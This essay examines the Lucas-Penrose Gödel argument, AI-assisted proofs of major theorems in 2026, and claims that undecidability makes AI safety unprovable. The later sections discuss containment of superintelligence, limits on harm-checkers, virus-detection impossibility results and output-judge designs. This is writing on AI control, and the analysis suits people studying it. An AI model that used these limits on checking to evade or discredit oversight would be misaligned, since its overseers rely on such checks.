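Lucas answered that people's inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". Someone who notices a contradiction usually withdraws one side of it, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm any statement. This rules out the simplest version of Putnam's suggestion, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes two subtler versions. The machine might use a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything, or its contradiction might be so remote that it never affects ordinary reasoning. Lucas considered machines designed to keep a contradiction from emerging, and thought them too arbitrary and irrational to be models of the mind. But people may also be arbitrary in the parts of their reasoning they rarely use.

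Krajewski notes that Lucas's supporters can complain that his critics disagree with each other. Some critics hold that people may be consistent machines without knowing it, while others hold that people may be inconsistent machines. The critics don't need to agree, because Lucas's argument fails whether or not people are consistent.

In 1962 C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and anyone else can say so. A computer could print it. The example suggests that being unable to consistently assert a true sentence is not a sign of being a machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douglas Hofstadter later argued against Lucas along similar lines, and Martin and Engleman defended Lucas against him.

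### A machine that cannot identify its own program

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf asked what would follow if all of Lucas's assumptions were explicit. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (Benacerraf, 2003), which first appeared in 1967, he derives a contradiction from three assumptions about a person and a particular machine:

- The machine can prove everything that the person can.
- The person can prove that the machine is capable of basic arithmetic.
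- The person can prove that everything the machine proves is something the person can prove too.

If the last two hold, the person can work out that the machine is consistent, since a person cannot, in the relevant sense, prove anything false. The machine must then be able to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Lucas concluded that the first assumption is false. But Gödel's theorems require only that one of the three be false, and it could be either of the other two. In that case, a person might be a machine with a program too complicated for that person to identify.

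Constructing a machine's Gödel sentence requires knowing its program. Benacerraf points out that someone who can see only a black box's output cannot construct its Gödel sentence, and that people may be in much the same position with regard to themselves. He writes that a machine unable to discover its own program could not obey the injunction to "know thyself". Like Avron after him, he insists that a philosophical conclusion needs a philosophical premise.

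Lucas replied in 1968 in *Satan stultified* (Lucas, 2003). He said that he had offered a way to refute anyone who claims that a particular machine is equivalent to him, and had never meant to give a single proof covering all machines. In his view, an opponent who says only "you are some machine or other" has said nothing worth arguing about.

This is too dismissive. Saying that the mind is some machine or other is informative, just as saying that a disease has a genetic cause is informative even before anyone has found the gene.

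Lucas also had a reply to an opponent who names a specific machine. He would ask whether that machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, the machine is inconsistent and is not a model of a mind. If it cannot, the machine is consistent, because an inconsistent machine could prove anything. Its Gödel sentence is then true, and Lucas can say so. This reply works only if the opponent knows the answer. Lucas thought that anyone who claimed to know a machine was equivalent to him should know this too. But someone could have excellent evidence that a machine reasons like a particular person without knowing whether it would ever contradict itself.

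As a last resort, Lucas argued that an opponent who claims a machine is equivalent to him thereby accepts the missing premise, that the machine is consistent. Lucas could then conclude that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. However, he reaches this conclusion only by supposing that he is the machine, and the machine may be able to reason in the same way from the same supposition. He has still not asserted anything outright that the machine cannot. Penrose later tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a proof.

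### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose first took up the subject in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*. His conclusion, as he later stated it, is that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true, where a sound algorithm is one that yields only truths. Koellner agrees that this follows from Gödel's theorem and points out that Gödel had said much the same. But mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm that nobody can know to be sound, or one that is slightly unsound.

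Penrose went much further, concluding that no algorithm can account for mathematical understanding, that consciousness must arise from quantum processes, and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics. His claims about physics depend on the premise that the mind uses no algorithm at all, which his argument does not establish.

His next book, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), contains two arguments. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, observed that most readers had ignored the second, although it was much the more interesting and novel. It tries to get by without anyone having to inspect a formal system and find it sound:

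1. Suppose that a mathematician can prove exactly the theorems of some formal system F. Call this supposition S.
2. Everything she can prove is true. So, given S, everything that F proves is true.
3. Let F′ be F with S added as an extra axiom. Given S, the new axiom is true, so everything that F′ proves is true as well.
4. Given S, therefore, F′ is consistent. Its Gödel sentence is true, and F′ does not prove it.
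5. The mathematician can follow this reasoning herself. So she can prove the statement "if S, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true".
6. Given S, F proves everything that she can prove, including that statement. Since F′ also has S as an axiom, F′ proves its own Gödel sentence.
7. This contradicts step 4, so S is false. F could have been any formal system, so no machine matches her.

This improves on Lucas's argument because the soundness of F now follows from the supposition. But it relies on two principles about human proof. One is that everything the mathematician can prove is true. The other is that she can prove whatever she establishes by this kind of reasoning, even when the conclusion is about her own ability to prove things.

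Chalmers pointed out that these principles contradict each other even without S. Results by the logicians John Myhill and Richard Montague show why. Let D be the sentence "the mathematician cannot prove D". If she could prove D, it would be true, and then she could not prove it. So she cannot prove D, which makes D true. But by following this reasoning, she has just proved D.

That derivation does not depend on whether the mathematician is a machine. The contradiction in Penrose's final step could therefore come from his principles about proof, and it gives no particular reason to reject the assumption that she is a machine.

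The logician Solomon Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, admired the book's exposition but objected to technical mistakes in its treatment of Gödel's theorems. Such mistakes do not necessarily invalidate an argument. In a 1996 reply to his critics, Penrose acknowledged some technical slips, restated the new argument in a paragraph and continued to hold that the human mind can perceive its own soundness. That claim is one of the principles that create the problem, so his reply left the most serious objection unanswered. He was still defending the argument in 2006, at a conference for the centenary of Gödel's birth.

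### What the assumptions can prove

Lucas's and Penrose's arguments failed, but it is hard to rule out that a cleverer one might succeed. Koellner addresses this by writing down the assumptions that the older arguments seem to use, making them as generous as possible, and asking what anyone could prove from them. The resulting framework, EAT, combines standard arithmetic and a standard theory of truth with an idealised mind. This mind knows every truth of pure logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. It draws every consequence of what it knows, is never wrong, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it.

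William Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction within this framework in the 1980s. To see whether one can go further and show that the mind surpasses machines, it is necessary to distinguish three claims:

- Some machine proves exactly what the mind can prove. Reinhardt showed that this is consistent with the assumptions.
- The mind knows that some machine proves exactly what it can prove. Timothy Carlson showed in 2000 that this is consistent with them too.
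- There is a particular machine that the mind knows to prove exactly what it can prove. Reinhardt showed that this contradicts the assumptions.

The last two claims are easy to confuse. Someone can know that one ticket in a lottery will win without knowing which one. Similarly, in EAT, the mind can know that it is a machine but cannot know which machine it is.

Since the assumptions of EAT are consistent with the mind being a machine, no valid argument from them can show that it is not one. This is a much stronger criticism than finding a gap in Lucas's reasoning, because it applies to every possible argument from the same assumptions. A supporter of Lucas's conclusion would have to add an assumption to EAT, and Koellner finds it hard to see what else Lucas and Penrose were relying on in their earlier arguments.

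Penrose's new argument does not fit into EAT because it needs notions of truth and provability that apply to statements containing those same notions. Unrestricted notions of this kind lead to paradox. The sentence D is one example, and the Liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", is another. Logicians have devised many theories that avoid the paradoxes by weakening some principle about truth or proof. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner, 2018) examines a natural one called DTK. In DTK, Gödel's disjunction is provable but Penrose's argument is invalid. Neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted, even with stronger principles about provability. Gödel had hoped that resolving the paradoxes would yield a proof that minds are not machines, but this resolution yields no proof either way.

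Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, looks for another theory of truth in which Penrose's argument works and finds that no consistent theory allows all the steps in a straightforward way. Even in a version that states the principles about proof in terms of truth, the principles about truth that the argument needs are inconsistent on their own.

Stern does find a different argument for Penrose's conclusion that is valid in a reasonable theory of truth. In this theory, neither the Liar sentence nor its negation is true, and a statement "A or B" is true only if A is true or B is true. So the statement "the Liar sentence or its negation" is not true. But every formal system that uses ordinary logic proves this statement, because it has the form "A or not A". The mind proves only truths, so it cannot prove the statement, and therefore no such system matches the mind.

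Stern considers this argument unconvincing because it exploits a pathological feature of the theory. The argument does not use Gödel's theorem, and it does not support the view that human insight exceeds computation, because the mind differs from the machine only by failing to prove a trivial statement.

### A new reading of the second incompleteness theorem

Lucas's argument also draws on the common belief that a consistent system cannot verify its own consistency. In *Provability of Consistency* (November 2026), Artemov argued that this belief misreads Gödel's second theorem. He accepts the theorem, which shows that standard arithmetic cannot prove a particular sentence stating that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. But he denies that this sentence is the right way to express consistency, which he regards as a property of each actual, finite proof.

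Artemov describes a procedure that takes any proof in standard arithmetic and shows that it does not end in 0 = 1. The procedure first measures the complexity of the statements in the proof. Arithmetic cannot define truth for all its own statements at once, but it can define truth for statements up to any given level of complexity, so the procedure picks a definition that covers the proof. It then shows that the axioms are true under this definition and that each rule preserves truth. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it cannot be the last line. Standard arithmetic can prove that the procedure always works.

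These separate verifications do not together prove Gödel's sentence, because more complicated proofs require more of arithmetic's infinitely many axioms. Artemov also admits that a formal result of this kind is not enough on its own. He gives a trick procedure that, given a proof of 0 = 1, uses the contradiction to derive whatever it needs. Arithmetic can prove the same thing about this procedure, so people have to judge informally whether a procedure contains a real argument for consistency.

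Artemov overstates his findings when he says that they "dismantle the Lucas-Penrose argument". Lucas needs only one true sentence that the machine cannot prove, and Artemov concedes that a consistent machine still cannot prove its standard consistency sentence. The paper does weaken Lucas's further claim that machines, unlike people, cannot reflect fully on their own performance. But the fatal gap in Lucas's argument concerns what a person can know about a machine, and Artemov's result does not affect it.

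### The conclusion that survives

The conclusion that survives is roughly the one Gödel drew in 1951. Nobody can know with mathematical certainty both that everything a particular machine proves is correct and that it proves everything they can prove themselves. His disjunction also survives for those who accept its premise that an idealised mind has a definite mathematical output. According to Krajewski, Gödel told the logician Hao Wang in 1972 that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist and might "even be empirically discoverable", though people could not prove the equivalence.

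Even this conclusion applies only to idealized minds. In 1983 a critic named Boyer pointed out that a person produces only finitely many statements in a lifetime, so a machine could store them all. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas replied that the question is what a living person could still go on to do. That is a reasonable way to frame a question about the nature of the mind. But for someone deciding whether to fund AI research, the relevant comparison is between real machines and real mathematicians, and Gödel's theorem doesn't show that either is more capable.

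A policymaker who read *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1989 could rightly have concluded that nobody would ever prove that a particular machine was both sound and exactly equal to humans in mathematical ability. But the book gave no good reason to expect machines to be worse than mathematicians at proving theorems.

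## The Gödel argument after AI began proving theorems

The formal claim of Lucas and Penrose is that, for any machine, an idealised mind can prove some truth of arithmetic that the machine can't. Penrose also made a public claim about real people and real computers, that mathematics takes a kind of understanding which no computer has. Only a further argument in logic could settle the formal claim. But in 2026, computers began helping to solve problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, which is very surprising if the public claim is true.

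### Penrose's public claim

Both of Penrose's books on the mind were bestsellers. According to Plus, a popular mathematics magazine, Penrose argued in them that part of human thought follows no algorithm. This part supposedly arises from quantum effects in the brain and accounts for self-awareness and the "capacity for leaps of inspiration".

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) separates objections about what a digital system can do from objections about its physical make-up. Penrose's message contains one of each, a claim that people have an ability computers lack and a claim about quantum effects. Evidence about what computers achieve bears on the first claim but not the second.

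Penrose gave a concrete example in March 2017, when his new Penrose Institute published a chess position designed to defeat computers. White has only a king and four pawns. Black is ahead by a queen, two rooks, three bishops and a pawn, but can move only the bishops. White can draw by moving the king around, as long as White never captures a rook or advances one particular pawn. Doggers reported in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* that after five minutes the chess program Stockfish 8 still rated Black the equivalent of 28 pawns ahead. Penrose said there were "things that the human mind achieves that even the most powerful supercomputer cannot".

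Frederic Friedel replied in ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) that programs misjudge the position but would probably still draw it. They would move the king about until their search reached the draw that follows fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. He thought a chess study he had published in 1992 was a better test, because programs choose a losing move in it.

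Chess has finitely many positions, so a computer could in principle solve it completely, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. Penrose's chess puzzle could therefore test only the public claim. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. They collected 53 positions of this type, including Penrose's, and AlphaZero solved about 4%. After practising from the same positions without access to the solutions, it solved 96%, and a further change to its training raised this to 100%. They concluded that the puzzles pose "no fundamental or incomputable problem".

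However, AlphaZero did not seem insightful. After practising on one Penrose position, it succeeded on another only 12% of the time, whereas a person who sees why one blocked position is a draw can presumably apply the idea to the next. The puzzle was fair evidence about the chess programs of 2017, but it gave no reason to think their weakness was permanent.

In a 2024 conversation, Penrose was still arguing that consciousness goes beyond computable physics. The Foundational Questions Institute posted the conversation, *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*, on 6 November 2026. Two weeks later, an AI-assisted proof settled the most famous open problem in mathematics.

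### From counterexamples to proofs

Until that autumn, one could reasonably say that AI's best mathematical results came from searching. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* describes a careful version of this point, made on 12 August by the Cambridge mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers. A proof of a general statement has to cover every case, while a counterexample needs only one object, which one can search for by guessing repeatedly. Most of the celebrated AI results were counterexamples, including the one that disproved the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture in geometry.

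Gowers accepted that language models could prove difficult statements as well as disprove them, but their strongest proofs did not match their strongest disproofs. He thought they lacked a "nose", the sense of when an approach is working and when to drop it. Published papers leave out the dead ends, so models have little to learn this from. He described a model repeatedly writing that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounds promising "until it has happened five times" without progress.

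Gowers expected models to keep improving, and they improved quickly. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) singles out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that certain solutions of an equation connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Checking solutions one by one could disprove it, by finding one off the line, but could never prove it.

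Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Both combine products that take one number from each row and column, but the determinant subtracts half of those products while the permanent adds them all. There are quick ways to compute the determinant, but the theorem rules out any comparably quick way to compute the permanent using additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n by n grid takes at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant c. That grows faster than any polynomial, though far more slowly than the roughly 2ⁿ operations of the best known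 method.

Both proofs end with a diagonalisation, the technique behind Gödel's theorem and Turing's proof about the halting problem.

The next day OpenAI proved that the time needed to multiply two large n by n matrices grows essentially as n^(9/4). Its October results had included a method that fast, and the new proof showed that no method can be faster. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected a limit of this kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

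These are all general statements, so Gowers's contrast between strong disproofs and weaker proofs no longer describes AI's record. Sceptics could once ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it, but that is harder to say of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named the problem in advance as a warning sign of very advanced AI. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in about 2035.

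### Why the proofs leave the formal claim alone

Alpöge released his proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from axioms by fixed rules. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran such a check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore a theorem of one particular formal system.

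Under the formal claim, a machine may prove that theorem and any number of others, but it will miss some further truth, such as its system's Gödel sentence, that an idealised mind would not miss. Theorems proved by AI therefore cannot contradict the claim, nor could computers' failures to solve particular problems ever have supported it.

Gödel's second theorem did affect how people checked the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof after runs of several independent checking programs. Two of these programs are formally proved never to accept a false proof, but this guarantee is "relative to set theory". It has to rest on something beyond Lean's own logic, which cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Artemov argues that his reading of the second theorem removes a supposed barrier to self-verifying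 machines. Nobody needed such a machine here, because people could rely on several checkers written by different programmers.

Koellner's example of a system whose consistency is hard to see was arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added. The proof also shows that this system is consistent, if Lean's axioms are sound, and a machine did much of the work.

### Proving without understanding

The November results count against the public claim. If hard mathematics needed an ability that computers lack, computers should not have been able to contribute so much to these proofs.

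One reply is that a person supplied the understanding. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided Claude for months, and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. This is reasonable for the Riemann proof, but not for all the others. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. In November three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network, which had been an open problem for decades. They credited AI with all the main ideas and said their own work was verifying and simplifying them.

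A deeper reply is that proving a theorem is not the same as understanding it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI doesn't think or reason as people do. The new proofs give this view some support. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Marcus complains that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent much of her career on the Unique Games Conjecture, found OpenAI's paper on the conjecture almost unreadable without AI help and its citations often irrelevant.

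The reply may be right about what goes on inside a language model, but it weakens Penrose's case. The evidence that mathematicians have a non-computational kind of understanding was what they could achieve with it. If a machine can prove such theorems without understanding anything, people's proofs of them are not good evidence of a special ability.

One could test whether AI understands its proofs by asking it for an explanation that experts can use. Progress has been mixed. Within five days of the announcement, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude had rewritten the 17 million lines of Lean in about 76,000. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide for human readers, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Experts have had more success with AI's October proof of a weaker statement, which they had already unpacked when Quanta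 Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared.

Gowers said he would accept that AI had shown originality if it produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which concerns how many points one can choose in a many-dimensional grid without three of them lying in a line. That proof used a method unlike anything he had considered trying. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture may be a candidate, since Moshkovitz wrote that it introduces a "completely new bizarre code". Specialists will have to understand the proof before anyone can say whether it meets Gowers's test.

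Building a new theory would be a harder test. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, an August 2026 essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, conceded that AI was good at recombining ideas but found no case where it had developed a substantial new conceptual framework. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) discusses a kind of invention in which mathematicians turn their own practice into an object of study. Gödel did this when he coded proofs as numbers. Today's models have been trained on texts about Gödel, so a fair experiment would train one only on texts from before 1931 and see whether it came up with anything similar, though there may be too little such text to train a capable model.

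Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness can consistently reject all of these tests, because they assess only a system's output. But that view implies nothing about which theorems AI can prove.

### A repaired version of the argument

Lucas's argument failed because a person has to know that a machine is consistent before asserting its Gödel sentence. Panigrahy and Sharan repair the argument by making the missing knowledge an explicit assumption, which they call trust. In the simplest version of their proof, an AI called A is given a program and answers "stops", "runs forever" or "don't know". A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question.

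1. Write a program G that asks A about G itself. If A answers "stops", G goes into an endless loop. After any other answer, G stops.
2. The answer "stops" would be wrong, because G would then loop. The answer "runs forever" would also be wrong, because G would then stop.
3. So if A never makes a false claim, it has to answer "don't know".
4. G therefore stops. Anyone who assumes that A never makes a false claim can work this out and give the answer that A can't.

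The general proof, in which the program examines a record of the AI's run, also covers AIs that answer at random or might never finish. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, Panigrahy and Sharan compare people only with an AI that makes no false claims and that those people trust. That trust can come from either a proof or testing.

This theorem is correct, but it gives people a smaller advantage than it may seem to. A person's conclusion that G stops is only as reliable as their trust that A never errs. A might also be able to prove that G stops if A never errs, but it cannot answer "stops", because giving that answer would make it false. In this simple version, a person doesn't even need to trust A, because if A answers "don't know", anyone can run G and watch it stop. The advantage comes from being outside A, so a second AI that trusted A could also answer correctly about G, though it would be unable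 to answer correctly about some other program.

The definition of accuracy forbids even a tiny chance of a false answer, but loosening it does not help much. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider an AI that answers "stops" with some probability, and its answer counts as accurate if the program's real chance of stopping is within 0.25 of that probability. They construct a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but this AI always abstains on it.

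The result sounds so dramatic because of its definition of human-level reasoning, which no individual mathematician would meet. Panigrahy and Sharan defend the definition by analogy with chess, saying that a system that struggled with positions most players find easy would lack part of human cognition. But a chess position is the same for every player, whereas G is built to contradict one particular AI. AlphaZero learned to solve Penrose's position with practice, but however A is retrained, there will still be problems of this kind that it cannot solve.

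A language model that is allowed to announce only results that Lean has accepted comes close to being accurate and trusted in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense. Their theorem implies that people who trust Lean could answer a question that the model cannot. This limit does not rule out the model proving the Riemann hypothesis. It could matter more when people ask an AI to certify other software, because Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to other kinds of program behaviour, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state.

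## Undecidability and the claim that AI cannot be shown to be safe

Whether a program ever halts (the halting problem) and whether it ever enters a harmful state are both questions about its behaviour. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that nearly all such questions are undecidable. People who argue that nobody can show an AI system to be safe usually rely on Rice's theorem or a similar proof.

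### Rice's theorem

A behavioural property of a program depends only on what the program outputs for each input, including whether it ever finishes. "Never outputs the letter X" is a behavioural property, while "is less than 100 lines long" is not. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no single program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has the property.

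The proof shows that a perfect checker would solve the halting problem. Suppose harm means sending the signal that opens a valve in a chemical plant.

1. Suppose a checker C correctly determines, for every program, whether it would ever send the signal.
2. Take any program P and any input x. Write a new program R that runs P on x with P's output disconnected, and then sends the signal.
3. If P stops on x, R goes on to send the signal. If P runs forever, R never gets that far.
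4. C's verdict on R therefore reveals whether P stops on x. This works for every P and x, so C would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

For any other property, a program that only loops forever either has it or lacks it. Let Q be a program that differs from the loop in this respect, and let R run P on x and then behave like Q. If P stops on x, R behaves like Q. Otherwise, R behaves like the endless loop. A checker for the property would therefore again reveal whether P stops on x.

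The theorem rules out any single checker that is right about every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. For example, it takes one line to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never open the valve.

One can also build a checker that may answer "unknown." For example, it could approve any program with no instruction for sending signals and answer "unknown" about all the others. This checker never approves a harmful program, but it fails to approve many harmless ones, including R whenever P runs forever. Better checkers can approve more programs, but they will always miss some harmless ones. Panigrahy and Sharan's trusted AI, which must abstain on some programs, is a checker of this kind. Anyone who can choose which programs to run can reject those marked "unknown."

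### Computer viruses

Computer security researchers have had about forty years to learn what such a theorem means in practice. Fred Cohen, who first formally defined computer viruses, described a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) proved that no procedure can identify every virus correctly. Given a procedure D that is supposed to do so, Cohen's program runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D classifies it as not a virus, so D is wrong whichever result it returns.

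Another detector might catch that program, since it defeats only D. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs Cohen's result with a stronger one, that some viruses are undetectable. It describes a single virus that rewrites itself as it spreads and can take a form that contains a copy of whatever detector people are using, so every detector makes mistakes about it.

Cohen (1987) reported in *Computer Viruses* that defence was infeasible in large classes of systems, but also presented several defensive schemes. Companies later built a large industry around imperfect detection. A typical scanner searches files for sequences of bytes taken from known viruses. Rice's theorem does not apply to this search because it depends on a file's text, not its behaviour. However, the scanner misses a new virus until someone adds its sequence to the list, and it occasionally flags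 a harmless file.

The people who sell virus detection know the theorems well. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur, two of whom worked for a security company, reviewed both the undecidability results in their field and what analysts can do in practice. The undecidable problems include detecting viruses, recognising behaviour that appears only after some trigger, and telling when a running program unpacks hidden code.

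Viruses are a demanding test because virus writers search for the worst case. They can buy a scanner and keep altering a virus until the scanner no longer detects it. Detection has still been worth paying for, since it stops many attacks and victims can often recover from the rest. Cohen's 1984 proof implied that no product would ever catch every virus without false alarms, but not that detection was pointless. The comparison is less reassuring for AI failures that nobody could recover from, because stopping most of them may not be enough.

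### The harm-checking proof and its press coverage

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the same reasoning to AI far more intelligent than people. The paper assumes that some procedure can determine, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. It then constructs a program that, like R, runs an arbitrary Turing machine and afterwards does something harmful. Applied to this program, the procedure would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

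"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" applies this result to superintelligence by assuming that the AI can simulate any Turing machine and that its programming language includes an operation that harms people. The first assumption is reasonable for anything that runs on a general-purpose computer. But an AI that can run any program is still one particular program, and its developers can ask whether any input would make it do harm. If the AI runs whatever it is given, including the harmful operation, the answer is yes. Only the question of which inputs are dangerous remains undecidable.

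For other designs, it may be possible to prove that the answer is no. A program written in a language with no instruction for deleting files will never delete a file, even though there is no general method for determining which programs in that language stop.

Yampolskiy made a related concession in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), writing that Alfonseca and colleagues succeed "only for arbitrary programs". In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), Fox goes further, arguing that Rice's theorem cannot in general determine whether a trait such as being moral is decidable for a machine. Fox adds that certainty about any given system is still "a tremendously high bar", because it requires a mathematical proof based on exact descriptions of both the system and what people want from it.

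Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers". Among the Turing machines of a given size that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols. The record holder with five states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had been able to prove that about forty other machines never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that the record holder was the champion. The general problem is still undecidable, and six states are much harder, but undecidability in general was a poor guide to whether people could settle the five-state case.

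The publicity in January 2021 overstated the theorem. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, announced that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI", though it correctly explained further down that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. Technology Decisions' *Can we control super-intelligent AI?* (2021) answered the question in its title with "Scientists think not". ProcessOnline's *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable* (2021) repeated the opening of the release almost word for word. The paper's own title also overstated the result by omitting any qualification.

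In the release, Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the paper, called such a checking algorithm unusable because people might never know whether it was still analysing the threat. A time limit removes this particular problem, because the operator can refuse to run any program that the checker has not approved within, say, an hour.

The paper's closing discussion is more careful than its title. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of absolute safety, confident for practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and say that this question cannot be settled with computability theory. A policymaker in 2021 could rightly have concluded from the theorem that nobody would ever build a universal safety checker, but the theorem left open whether developers could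 show a particular AI system to be safe.

### Why the halting problem does not rule out superintelligence

In September 2026, InternetUA published a news article that used the halting problem to argue against the "singularity", under a headline about a century-old formula refuting the main myth about AI. According to the article, futurists such as Ray Kurzweil believe that self-improving machines will solve absolutely every problem. The halting problem refutes that belief, but superintelligence usually means something much weaker. Alfonseca and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", which compares machines only with people.

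The halting problem could rule out a machine smarter than people only if people could solve it. *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind* (Mind Matters, 2025) presents roughly this kind of argument by Winston Ewert, who uses Turing's result to claim that human thought cannot be reduced to algorithms. His argument has the same weakness as Lucas's, because nobody has shown that people can tell, for every program, whether it halts. People needed decades and a great deal of computing to settle the question for Turing machines with five states.

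Fox argues that no machine, however intelligent, can compute anything a Turing machine cannot, since known physics seems to offer no way to do so. Brains are physical too, so the same limit presumably applies to them. Machines have beaten the best human players at chess and Go despite this limit.

Rice's theorem shows only that no AI could fully check every other AI, which is a weaker claim than InternetUA's that no AI could fully check another. The theorem doesn't rule out one AI fully checking another that developers had built to be checked.

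### Building only what people can check

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make this reply in detail in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that developers can instead start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Similarly, any sum of even numbers is even, so nobody has to check each sum. The method gives infinitely many systems with the property, though it leaves out many others that might also be safe.

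Most of all, they want to build in a guarantee that the system halts. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, but a language model that writes until it produces an end marker, or an agent that keeps calling the model, might never finish. A counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps solves this, and developers already limit the length of a model's answers this way.

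Melo and colleagues write that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is true if one fixed limit on the number of steps covers all inputs, because the program can then read only a limited amount of input, and a checker could in principle try every possibility. Without this limit, guaranteed halting is not enough. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program P on an input x for n steps, and does harm if P has stopped by then. It halts for every n, but a general method for determining whether such programs are ever harmful would solve the halting problem.

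There are far too many possible inputs to try them all. An input of L bits can take 2ᴸ values, and a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that checking them all would be intractable, and suggest designing systems so that the number to check is more like 2⁸⁰. Even 2⁸⁰ checks would take a million computers, each doing a billion checks a second, about 38 years.

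They also propose a score that falls the longer a system runs, so that stopping eventually becomes the best choice. This guarantees halting only if the system maximises the score, and getting a trained system to pursue the goal its developers specified is part of the alignment problem.

The most practical suggestion from Melo and colleagues is to filter the network's outputs through a "judge" program. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead gives a standard answer that the judge is known to accept. Every answer the system gives therefore passes the judge, whatever the network's weights are. This proves the system safe if the judge accepts only safe outputs. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

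### Security proofs for real software

Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed formal verification (mathematically proving that a program meets a precise specification) for superintelligence. They wrote that the techniques were available only for "highly restricted classes of programs and inputs", such as train scheduling.

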